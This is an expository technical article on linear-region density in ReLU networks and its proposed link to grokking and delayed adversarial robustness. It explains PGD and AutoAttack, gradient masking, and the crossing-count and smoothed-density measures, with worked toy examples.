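# Linear-region density in neural networks and the late arrival of generalization and adversarial robustness

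## Grokking, adversarial examples and piecewise-linear networks

A neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) computes a piecewise-linear function. It divides the input space into regions and applies one affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each. Training moves the borders of these linear regions, so their density near any given input changes. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported that the density around the data falls late in training. They linked this fall to delayed generalization, known as grokking, and to delayed robustness to adversarial examples.

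### Grokking

A classifier learns from a training set of labelled examples. At each step, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. A network *interpolates* the training data when it classifies nearly every training example correctly. Its *test accuracy* is the share of correct answers it gives on examples not used in training. In most applications, training and test accuracy rise roughly together, and test accuracy improves little after interpolation.

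Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described an exception in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models), with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, on tables of binary operations such as addition or division modulo 97. Each equation was one example, and each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no access to the numbers' digits or order. In their best-known run, the operation was division and the training set held half of the table's 9,312 equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. The loss on those unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which most practitioners would have taken as a reason to stop training.

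Power and colleagues set up that run to make the delay long. They switched off weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other interventions. Reducing the training data also lengthened the median time to generalization. On a table of permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25–30% of the entries, each 1% cut in training data increased that time by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed close together.

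Image classifiers do not normally grok, but in *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied all the initial weights by a constant α greater than 1 (α = 9 in one set of runs). The network was a multilayer perceptron, three layers deep and 200 neurons wide, with ReLU activations and a squared-error loss. It fitted the 1,000 images quickly, and its test accuracy improved much later. The same researchers and three co-authors had already tried this method in an appendix to *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), where they counted a run as a success once accuracy on unseen images passed 60%.

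Their explanation runs through the size of the weights. From a large starting point the optimizer soon finds a nearby setting that fits the training images and does badly on others. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, and weight decay does the rest of the work. It shrinks the overall norm of the weights roughly as $w(t) \approx w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$, where γ is the strength of the decay, so the network reaches the norm $w_c$ at which it generalizes after a time

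$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

On MNIST, this inverse relation to γ held for values between roughly 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

The recipe has become a standard testbed, though α varies. *Grokfast* (2024) enlarged the initial weights eightfold, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) used a factor of 6 for its grokking run and 1 for its comparison run. The effect is easily lost. Liu and colleagues found no grokking on MNIST at the standard initialization, and more training data reduced or removed it even with large weights. The loss also matters. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) obtained grokking only by reducing the training data to 200 images. Liu and colleagues called enlarging the initial weights to induce grokking "a bit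 artificial", and the MNIST results show that grokking can happen but are weaker evidence that it is typical.

During the long plateau, the accuracy curves give no sign of the coming change, so researchers look for another quantity that changes in the meantime, called a *progress measure*. Humayun and colleagues take the term from earlier work by Barak and others and define it as a scalar with a causal link to the state of training. A causal link is a strong requirement, because many quantities drift during a long training run, and one that drifts before generalization does not necessarily cause it.

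### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered very slightly and that a classifier now gets wrong, although it classified the original correctly. Most work on images measures the alteration δ by its $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

An attacker with perturbation size ε may therefore change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the common choice ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by about 3% of the full range. These small changes add up. Suppose a class score has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Changing one pixel by 0.1 shifts the score by 0.001, while changing all of them by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, shifts it by 0.784.

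To find such a change, the attacker holds the weights fixed and searches over the image for a point where the loss $L$ on the correct label $y$ is high. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

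where α is now a step size. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Taking the sign discards the magnitudes, because every pixel has its own allowance of ε and the attacker saves nothing by moving some pixels less than others. Each pixel then moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or out of the valid brightness range, and the cycle repeats. The attack often begins from a random point inside the permitted box and may restart several times. The number of steps multiplied by α has to be large enough for the search to reach the edges of the box.

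A network's robust accuracy under an attack is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after the attack. This figure can only overstate the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust it, because when they restarted PGD from many random points, the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. However, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate may require thousands of iterations.

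In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and requires no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defenses. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

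One common source of such gaps is *gradient masking*: the attack fails because the gradient has vanished or points nowhere useful, while adversarial examples still exist within the permitted distance. Cross-entropy makes this easy to produce. A network turns its raw output scores, or logits, $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$, and the gradient of the loss for the correct class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

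If the network is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_k$ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly disappear, and computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decision on any input, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples, but PGD may no longer move at all. One defense in Croce and Hein's evaluation had 89.48% accuracy under their cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the full AutoAttack.

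Gradient masking was widespread in published defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that 7 of the 9 defenses it examined from a single conference relied on a form of it. Masking can also arise without any defense. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes cases in which a network appears to learn to mask its gradients without any design feature that obviously causes it. This could plausibly happen during long training, because a network that already classifies its training data correctly can lower its cross-entropy further just by scaling up its logits. A late rise in accuracy under PGD is therefore ambiguous evidence of robustness until other attacks confirm it.

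*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes routine checks for whether a model's gradients are healthy. If they are, a gradient-based attack should beat a gradient-free one, more iterations and a larger ε should each raise the attack's success rate, and an attack with no limit on ε should always succeed.

### Why a ReLU network is affine on each region

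A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. The result is its pre-activation. The ReLU then returns the pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise, so for any particular input each neuron is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. Every neuron that is on passes its pre-activation along unchanged, every neuron that is off contributes zero, and the network reduces to a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. For a network with one hidden layer,

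$$f(x) = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Ax + b,$$

$$A = W_2 D W_1, \qquad b = W_2 D b_1 + b_2,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. More layers add more matrices of the same kind.

Inputs close to one another usually switch on the same neurons and so share the same $A$ and $b$. A set of inputs that switch on the same neurons is called a linear region, and it has flat sides, like a many-dimensional polygon. Within a region, $A$ is the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It can change only at a region boundary, where some neuron's pre-activation is zero. The output does not jump there, because a neuron contributes nothing at the point where it switches.

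A network with one input and three hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}(x) - 2\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1) + \operatorname{ReLU}(x-2) - 0.5.$$

The network predicts "positive" where $f(x) > 0$ and "negative" elsewhere. Its neurons switch on at 0, 1 and 2, which gives four regions.

| Region | Neurons on | f(x) | Slope | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
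| x < 0 | none | −0.5 | 0 | negative |
| 0 < x < 1 | first | x − 0.5 | 1 | negative up to 0.5, then positive |
| 1 < x < 2 | first and second | 1.5 − x | −1 | positive up to 1.5, then negative |
| x > 2 | all three | −0.5 | 0 | negative |

The graph is a flat line with a triangular bump. The region boundaries are at 0, 1 and 2, and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, consists of the points 0.5 and 1.5. Moving from 0.9 to 1.1 crosses a region boundary without changing the class, whereas moving from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the class within a single region. An adversarial example can therefore lie in the same region as the original input. Changing the final constant from −0.5 to −0.25 moves the decision boundary to 0.25 and 1.75 but leaves the region boundaries in place, and changing it to −2 removes the decision boundary.

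Depth can make region boundaries coincide with decision boundaries. Suppose $f(x)$ feeds a neuron in a second layer. That neuron's pre-activation is zero at exactly 0.5 and 1.5, so this single neuron adds two region boundaries, both on the decision boundary of $f$.

The same toy network also shows gradient masking in its simplest form, in which a wide, flat region around a data point can defeat a weak attack without giving real protection. The input −0.1 belongs to the negative class. With an ε of 0.7, an attack can reach 0.6, which the network classifies as positive, so an adversarial example exists. But the gradient at −0.1 is zero, so PGD started from the input itself never moves, and the point is wrongly counted as robust. A random start anywhere between 0 and 0.6 would succeed.

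This picture is exact only for piecewise-linear networks. Humayun and colleagues also studied transformers with GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, for which "regions" are an approximation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also reported grokking in linear regression, where the model has a single region and no region boundaries, so moving boundaries cannot explain every case of grokking.

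### The 2024 claim

Humayun and colleagues estimate the density of linear regions near an input by counting the neurons whose pre-activation changes sign across a small probe around it. By their account, region boundaries first crowd around the data while the network is fitting its training set. Much later, the boundaries move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary, leaving the training points inside large linear regions. Humayun and colleagues call this late phase region migration and claim that it causes grokking. They use it to explain the late rise in test accuracy on modular arithmetic and on MNIST with enlarged weights. They also use it to explain delayed robustness, their name for a late rise in accuracy on adversarial examples, which they observed under PGD in networks with ordinary initial weights and no adversarial training. The "always" in their title extends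 the claim to deep networks in general, although they report that batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, prevents the late robustness or greatly delays it. They also say they have no theory of why the migration comes so late. Even so, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, treat delayed robustness as established and general. The boundaries could move as Humayun and colleagues describe without causing the late gains in accuracy.

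## How the density of linear regions around a data point is measured

Humayun and colleagues call the density of region boundaries near an input its *local complexity* (LC) and measure it with their count of sign changes. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) instead use the term for the expected boundary area per unit volume when noise is added to the network's biases. Both definitions measure boundaries rather than count regions, because counting regions is feasible only when the network has very few input dimensions.

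### Why nobody counts the regions directly

Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension less than the space. In $d$ dimensions, $m$ hyperplanes produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$$

regions, which equals $2^m$ when $d$ is at least $m$. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, a first layer of 200 neurons normally produces $2^{200}$ regions, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$, and later layers cut these further. Looking only at a small neighbourhood doesn't necessarily help. If 30 hyperplanes meet inside it, it can still hold about a billion regions.

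A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting is NP-hard and #P-hard even with one hidden layer. (#P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.) With two or more hidden layers, even a good approximation is hard to compute. They also found that published work uses several conflicting definitions of "linear region". For example, the one-input network described earlier has four regions when counted by patterns of on and off neurons, but it computes only three different affine functions, because its output is −0.5 both below 0 and above 2.

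Exact methods therefore restrict the problem. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) finds the regions within a two-dimensional slice of the input space, typically a plane through three training images. The user chooses a polygon in that plane. The boundary of each first-layer neuron is a straight line in the plane, and these lines cut the polygon into cells. The first layer is affine on each cell, so the boundaries of the second-layer neurons are also straight lines within it. SplineCam cuts the cell along these lines, then repeats the process for each remaining layer. Since $n$ lines make at most on the order of $n^2$ cells, the work stays manageable. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions for a single layer of 1,000 neurons, and about 7 minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The result is exact, but a plane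 covers only two of the 784 dimensions in which an MNIST image can change. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future research.

AffineLens, a newer tool by Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, works in the full input space. It starts in one region and uses linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to find which neurons' boundaries form the region's walls. It then steps across each wall into the neighbouring region, and continues until it finds no new ones. Within each region it repeats the search for the next layer. Wei and colleagues proved that this procedure finds every region inside a bounded domain, but the number of regions soon becomes a problem. For a single layer of 64 neurons, with every input between −1 and 1, they counted:

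| Number of inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 742 |
| 3 | 15,800 |
| 4 | 188,312 |
| 5 | 2,149,855 |

In the worst case, the running time of exact tools grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Image experiments with these tools use two-dimensional views, as SplineCam does. Exact tools can therefore check an approximate measure in small cases, but they cannot replace it around real images.

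### Earlier measures

The oldest approach bounds the total number of regions. A network with $N$ ReLU neurons has at most $2^N$ regions, but only one if all its weights and biases are zero. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, argued that such bounds reveal little about ordinary networks. A known network with $3n+4$ neurons computes a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth, but when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a network with exponentially many regions.

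Hanin and Rolnick used three quantities that can be computed for a given network. The one-input network with boundaries at 0, 1 and 2 illustrates all three.

The number of linear regions along a line segment is one more than the number of boundaries it crosses, so a segment that crosses three boundaries passes through four regions. Even in a large network, the count is exact and takes little computation, because a line has only one dimension to search. For randomly initialized networks, the average number of regions on a segment has been proved to be proportional to the segment's length and to the number of neurons, so it does not grow exponentially with depth. However, a long line runs mostly through places far from any data, so this count describes a path through the input space rather than the surroundings of one image.

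The distance from an input to its nearest region boundary is a more local measure. Hanin and Rolnick gave an exact formula for it:

$$\operatorname{dist}(x)=\min_i \frac{|z_i(x)-b_i|}{\|\nabla z_i(x)\|}.$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the weighted sum that enters neuron $i$, and the neuron switches on when this sum exceeds $b_i$. The numerator is how far the neuron is from switching, and the denominator is how fast that gap changes as the input moves. The formula is exact even for deep networks, because every $z_i$ stays affine until the input reaches the first boundary. For the input 0.9, the three neurons give 0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, so the distance is 0.1. On networks trained on MNIST, the average distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. The measure's weakness is that it depends only on the nearest boundary, so an input with one boundary close by gets the same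 value as an input with fifty at that distance.

Their third quantity is the total area of the region boundaries inside a part of the input space, divided by that part's volume. With one input, the boundaries are points and the "area" is the number of points, so the segment from −1 to 3, which contains three of them, has a density of 3/4 per unit length. At random initialization, the average density is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. Patel and Montúfar later turned this quantity into a local measure for trained networks. They also mention that Zhu and colleagues had earlier computed an upper bound on the number of regions near a single data point.

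### The crossing count

Humayun and colleagues counted the neurons whose boundaries pass near an input instead of counting the regions near it. More boundaries usually mean more regions, and checking whether a neuron switches requires only running the network. For an input $x$, the method has five steps.

1. Choose $P$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_P$ of length 1, all at right angles to one another.
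2. Place two points on each direction, $x+rv_p$ and $x-rv_p$, where the radius $r$ is small. These $2P$ points are the corners of the probe.
3. Run all the corners through the first layer and record the sign of each neuron's pre-activation at each corner.
4. Count the neurons whose sign is not the same at every corner. The boundary of such a neuron must pass between two corners.
5. Pass the corners' outputs on to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts of all layers.

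Humayun and colleagues averaged the total over many inputs to get the LC curve, which they tracked through training. They normally used $P=25$ and $r=0.005$, which gives 50 corners per input, and averaged over 1,024 training images, 1,024 test images and 1,024 random points. On MNIST they used 1,000 training images and 10,000 each of test images and random points. Measuring LC at 1,000 inputs took about 28 seconds on one graphics card for a ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) trained on the full ImageNet dataset. The method doesn't use labels or the loss function.

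A small example has two inputs and one layer of three neurons, with pre-activations $x_1-1.2$, $x_1+x_2-1$ and $x_2-x_1-0.2$. The data point is $(1,1)$, and the two directions run along the axes. With $r=0.5$, the corners and pre-activations are:

| Corner | $x_1-1.2$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | $x_2-x_1-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1) | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| (0.5, 1) | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1.5) | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
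| (1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Sign differs? | yes | no | yes |

The count is 2. With $r=0.1$, the corners are (1.1, 1), (0.9, 1), (1, 1.1) and (1, 0.9). The pre-activations of the first and third neurons then lie between −0.3 and −0.1, and the second's lies between 0.9 and 1.1. No neuron's pre-activation changes sign between corners, so the count is 0. The network and the data point are the same in both cases, so a crossing count means little unless the radius is stated with it.

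### How far the probe reaches

The probe can miss a boundary that is closer to the input than $r$. Suppose a neuron's boundary lies at distance $d$ from $x$, and $n$ is the unit normal, the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. Moving from $x$ to the corner $x+rv_p$ covers a distance of $r\,(n\cdot v_p)$ towards the boundary, and moving to the opposite corner covers the same distance away from it. At least one corner lies beyond the boundary only if

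$$r\,\max_p |n\cdot v_p| > d.$$

In the example, the boundary of $x_1-1.2$ is 0.2 away and the boundary of $x_2-x_1-0.2$ is 0.14 away. The probe detects both at radius 0.2 because the nearer boundary runs diagonally to the probe's two directions, with $|n\cdot v_p|=0.71$ for each. If the probe is turned by 45 degrees, it detects the diagonal boundary at radius 0.14 and the other at 0.28. At $r=0.25$, the count is therefore 2 with the original directions and 1 with the turned ones. Humayun and colleagues choose the directions at random and average over many inputs, which evens out these differences.

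In high dimensions the condition is much stricter. The following figures are a calculation from the published settings and not results that Humayun and colleagues report. A random direction in $D$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given normal, and $n\cdot v_p$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size. The largest of 25 such values is typically about $2.2/\sqrt{D}$. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, so $D=3{,}072$ and the reach is about

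$$0.005\times\frac{2.2}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.0002.$$

On CIFAR-10, the probe's corners are 0.005 from the image, but the probe normally detects only boundaries within about 0.0002 of the image. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs, this reach is about 0.0004 at the same settings. Even a full set of 3,072 directions would raise the reach on CIFAR-10 only to about 0.0003. Similarly, in a test by Humayun and colleagues on a random network, the count levelled off as $P$ grew, and they concluded that a low-dimensional probe is good enough.

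These distances are short compared with the usual gaps between boundaries. If Hanin and Rolnick's range of $0.4/N$ to $1.5/N$ held for an MNIST network with 600 neurons, the nearest boundary would be 0.0007 to 0.0025 away on average. The probe would then often contain no boundary, unless training had concentrated the boundaries near the data.

The probe's reach is smaller still compared with that of an adversarial attack. An attacker who may change each value by up to ε can move towards a boundary by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of $n$. For a typical normal in 3,072 dimensions this sum is about 44, so ε = 0.03, the smallest value in Humayun and colleagues' experiments, allows a movement of about 1.3. If both figures refer to the same pixel scale, that is more than 6,000 times the reach of the probe. The crossing count can show that boundaries have left the immediate surroundings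 of an image, but not that the image's linear region extends as far as an attacker can move.

A larger radius would cover more of that distance. Humayun and colleagues report that the count follows similar curves during training for small and large probes. They note an exception in their shallowest MNIST network, where the late fall in LC appeared only with a coarser probe.

### Checks on the crossing count

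Humayun and colleagues ran several tests of the method, some much more demanding than others. In the easiest, they built a random network with 50 layers of 400 neurons and set all biases to zero, so that every neuron's boundary passed through the origin. A probe centred on the origin found all the boundaries at every radius from 0.0001 to 10, even with only two directions. Because the distance $d$ is zero for every neuron, a probe of any size meets the condition for detection and could not have missed a boundary. The test therefore confirms only that the program counts correctly.

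They also moved a probe away from the origin in a random network with nonzero biases. The count fell, consistent with the theoretical prediction that boundaries become sparser further out. In a network with two inputs, they computed the count at each point of a 300 × 300 grid and compared the resulting map with the exact one from SplineCam. A small probe traced the boundaries closely, and a larger probe gave a blurred version of the same map.

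In the most relevant test, Humayun and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron with a depth of 3 and a width of 200 on MNIST for 100,000 steps, saving 20 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they computed the crossing count and SplineCam's region count for 500 training images, using a radius of 0.001 for both. The two curves had the same shape, falling, rising and then falling again. Their values differed, as expected, because the crossing count is a number of neurons and SplineCam's is a number of regions. The agreement in shape is good evidence that the crossing count shows when the density rises and falls, but weaker evidence about the size of the changes. SplineCam's count also covers only a plane around each image.

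Deeper layers add another source of error. A first-layer boundary is flat, so if it separates any part of the probe from the rest, it also separates some of the corners. A boundary from a later layer can bend, so it may pass through the probe while leaving all the corners on the same side. This happens in the one-input network if its output feeds a second-layer neuron that switches at 0.5 and 1.5. A probe centred on 1 with $r=0.6$ has its corners at 0.4 and 1.6. The neuron's pre-activation is −0.1 at both corners, so the count misses both switches. The total count is 1, for the first-layer boundary at 1, but the probe contains three boundaries. With $r=0.1$ the probe contains only the boundary at 1, and the count is correct.

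To find out how small $r$ has to be, Humayun and colleagues measured how much a network's layers distort the probe. They treated the probe's corners as a graph and tracked how the distances between them changed, using 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10. In a convolutional network, distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large probes but stayed low for $r$ up to 0.014. A ResNet18 shrank the probe instead of stretching it, but the same limit applied. The usual radius of 0.005 is well below this limit, and for a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used 0.0001. A smaller radius makes the count more accurate in deep layers but covers a smaller neighborhood around the data point.

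Humayun and colleagues also applied the count to networks with GeLU activations, including a transformer trained on modular addition and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. These networks have no exact linear regions, because the slope of a GeLU changes gradually on both sides of zero. The method still counts sign changes, but a count of zero no longer means that the network is affine across the probe. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation is 0.3 at every corner adds nothing to the count, although the GeLU is about 90% as curved there as at zero. In the transformers, the count also covers only the fully connected layers, not the attention layers, which are also nonlinear. The count can still indicate how many neurons operate close to the most curved part of their activation function, but it is a looser proxy for these networks than for ReLU networks.

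### The smoothed density

Patel and Montúfar wanted a measure that they could use in proofs. The exact set of boundaries is awkward for this because it has no thickness, so the density at a single point is either zero or, on a boundary, infinite. Small changes to the weights can also create or destroy many regions, as with the sawtooth. They therefore average over copies of the network that have the same weights but independent Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation σ added to every bias. Noise in a bias shifts a neuron's boundary without turning it, so averaging blurs each sharp boundary into a band.

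The smoothed density at an input $x$ is the expected boundary area inside a small ball around $x$, divided by the ball's volume, as the ball's radius ε shrinks to zero:

$$f(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{boundary area in } B_\varepsilon(x)\right]}{\operatorname{vol}(B_\varepsilon(x))}.$$

The LC of the network is the average of $f(x)$ over the distribution of the data. Their Theorem 2 expresses it as a sum over neurons:

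$$\mathrm{LC}\approx\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\;\mathbb{1}\{\text{neuron } i \text{ is good at } x\}\right].$$

As before, $z_i(x)$ is the weighted sum that enters neuron $i$. The function $\rho_i$ is the probability density of the neuron's noisy bias, a bell curve centered on the trained value with standard deviation σ. The last factor is 1 if the neuron can affect the output at $x$ and 0 otherwise. The neuron can affect the output only if a path of active neurons connects it to the output. The expectation is over both the data and the noise.

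A network with one input and one neuron shows where the terms come from. Let the output be $v\operatorname{ReLU}(wx-b)$, so that the boundary is at $b/w$. It lies within ε of a given $x$ exactly when $b$ falls between $wx-|w|\varepsilon$ and $wx+|w|\varepsilon$. For small ε the probability of this is about $2\varepsilon|w|\,\rho(wx)$. Dividing by $2\varepsilon$, the length of the interval around $x$, gives

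$$f(x)=|w|\,\rho(wx).$$

The factor $|w|$ is the size of the neuron's gradient, and $\rho(wx)$ is the probability density of the bias at the value that would put the boundary at $x$. In a second layer, the gradient is a product of two weights, and the neuron contributes only where the neuron before it is on. The general proof instead uses the co-area formula, which extends a change of variables to many dimensions.

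Hanin and Rolnick had already derived a formula of the same form for the average boundary area in networks with random weights and biases. Patel and Montúfar keep the trained weights fixed, so their result describes one particular network. It also provides a practical method, which is to compute the gradient of every neuron at a sample of inputs and noisy biases, and then average. They state the result for fully connected networks with a single output. In an example with two inputs, their map of $f(x)$ was high where the exact boundaries were dense. Adding noise to the weights as well as the biases gave qualitatively similar results.

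### Where the two definitions disagree

For sharp boundaries, the two definitions describe nearly the same thing. If the boundary area per unit volume is $A$, a point has on average about $2hA$ boundaries within a short distance $h$, so a probe with reach $h$ gives a count roughly proportional to $A$. The crossing count also includes neurons that cannot affect the output, but this makes little difference because Patel and Montúfar found almost no such neurons in fully connected networks of reasonable width.

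The important difference between the two measures is the unit of length. Humayun and colleagues fix the radius $r$ in the input space, while Patel and Montúfar fix the noise σ in the biases. How far a given amount of noise moves a boundary depends on the size of the weights.

A ReLU network can change its weights without changing its function. As the SplineCam paper points out, one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by a constant κ and divide the next layer's weights by κ. For positive κ, every output stays the same, and so does the position of every boundary. The crossing count is also unchanged, since multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number does not alter its sign. The smoothed density does change. For the single neuron, multiplying $w$ and the bias by κ turns the blurred boundary into a bell curve of width $\sigma/(\kappa|w|)$. With $w=1$, a trained bias of 0 and σ = 0.1,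 the boundary is always at 0, and the measures take these values:

| κ | Width of the blur | f at x = 0 | f at x = 0.2 | Crossing count at x = 0.2, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.99 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 39.9 | practically 0 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same function. At $x=0.2$, the smoothed density first rises and then disappears, although nothing has moved.

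The same problem can arise during training, because the size of the weights rarely stays constant. If training lowers the cross-entropy further by enlarging the weights, for example, the blur around each boundary narrows. The smoothed density then falls at inputs outside the narrowed bands, even if no boundary moves. A late fall in the smoothed density therefore doesn't by itself show that boundaries have moved away from the data. Showing this would also require checking the scale of the weights or computing the crossing count, which rescaling does not affect.

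## How region density changes during training

When Humayun and colleagues tracked the crossing count through training, it usually fell, rose and then fell again. The final fall is clear in their curves, but the evidence that the region boundaries then gather near the decision boundary is weaker because it comes mostly from two-dimensional slices.

### Three phases

One of their main experiments used a multilayer perceptron with four layers and a width of 200, 1,000 MNIST images and ordinary initial weights. Over 100,000 training steps, LC went through three phases:

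1. In the *first descent*, LC falls soon after initialization.
2. In the *ascent*, region boundaries accumulate around the data and LC rises to a peak.
3. In the *second descent*, which began near step 10,000 in this run, LC falls around training and test images alike. It can end up lower around the training images than around the test images.

Each step used 200 images, so step 10,000 came after 2,000 passes through the training set. Humayun and colleagues call the third phase *region migration*. The probes sit at training images, test images and random points, so the LC curves show only that boundaries become sparser around the data, not that they gather near the decision boundary.

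The first two phases vary with the network. The first descent is missing in MNIST networks with enlarged initial weights, and it is barely visible in narrow networks, which start with a low LC. In fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary weights, LC rises sharply around the training images but not around test images or random points. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, LC follows almost the same curve around training and test images.

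The main text links the ascent to fitting, with LC generally rising until the network interpolates its training data. In the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy peaked during the ascent and stayed high during the second descent. According to the appendix, however, both training and test accuracy in the MNIST networks peaked during the first descent, before the ascent began, so those networks did not need it to reach their best accuracy.

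Humayun and colleagues describe the LC curve as a "double descent". That term usually refers to test error, which falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. The LC curve has a similar shape, but it plots the density of region boundaries over training time. The CIFAR-10 networks show that a rise in LC doesn't mean the network is getting worse on new data.

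### Where the boundaries go

During the second descent, LC also fell around random points drawn uniformly from the domain of the data. If the boundaries had simply moved from the images into the space between them, LC should have risen there. Humayun and colleagues found this perplexing and concluded that the boundaries must be gathering where there were no probes.

A network with one input and two neurons shows why this conclusion needs more support:

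$$f(x)=\frac{\operatorname{ReLU}(x+w)-\operatorname{ReLU}(x-w)}{w}-1.$$

The output is −1 to the left of $-w$, rises with slope $1/w$, and is 1 to the right of $w$. Suppose there is one training point of each class, at −1 and 1, and training reduces $w$ from 0.9 to 0.1. With a probe radius of 0.2, the measures change as follows:

| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Region boundaries | −0.9 and 0.9 | −0.1 and 0.1 |
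| Decision boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at the decision boundary | 1.1 | 10 |
| LC at each training point | 1 | 0 |
| Average LC over random points from −2 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This is the simplest form of region migration. Local complexity falls at the data, and the function becomes steeper at the decision boundary, where Humayun and colleagues also found the steepest regions. The average local complexity over random points stays the same because these points fall near the decision boundary in proportion to its share of the space, so the average includes the region boundaries that have moved there.

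The same holds in higher dimensions. For a small probe, the average LC over uniformly random points is roughly proportional to the total area of the region boundaries in the domain, wherever they are, so boundaries migrating into a zone of ordinary width would not lower it. A fall in the average therefore has two likely explanations. The total area may have shrunk, for example because some boundaries left the domain or became less folded. Or the boundaries may have packed into a zone so thin that the 10,000 random probes almost always missed it.

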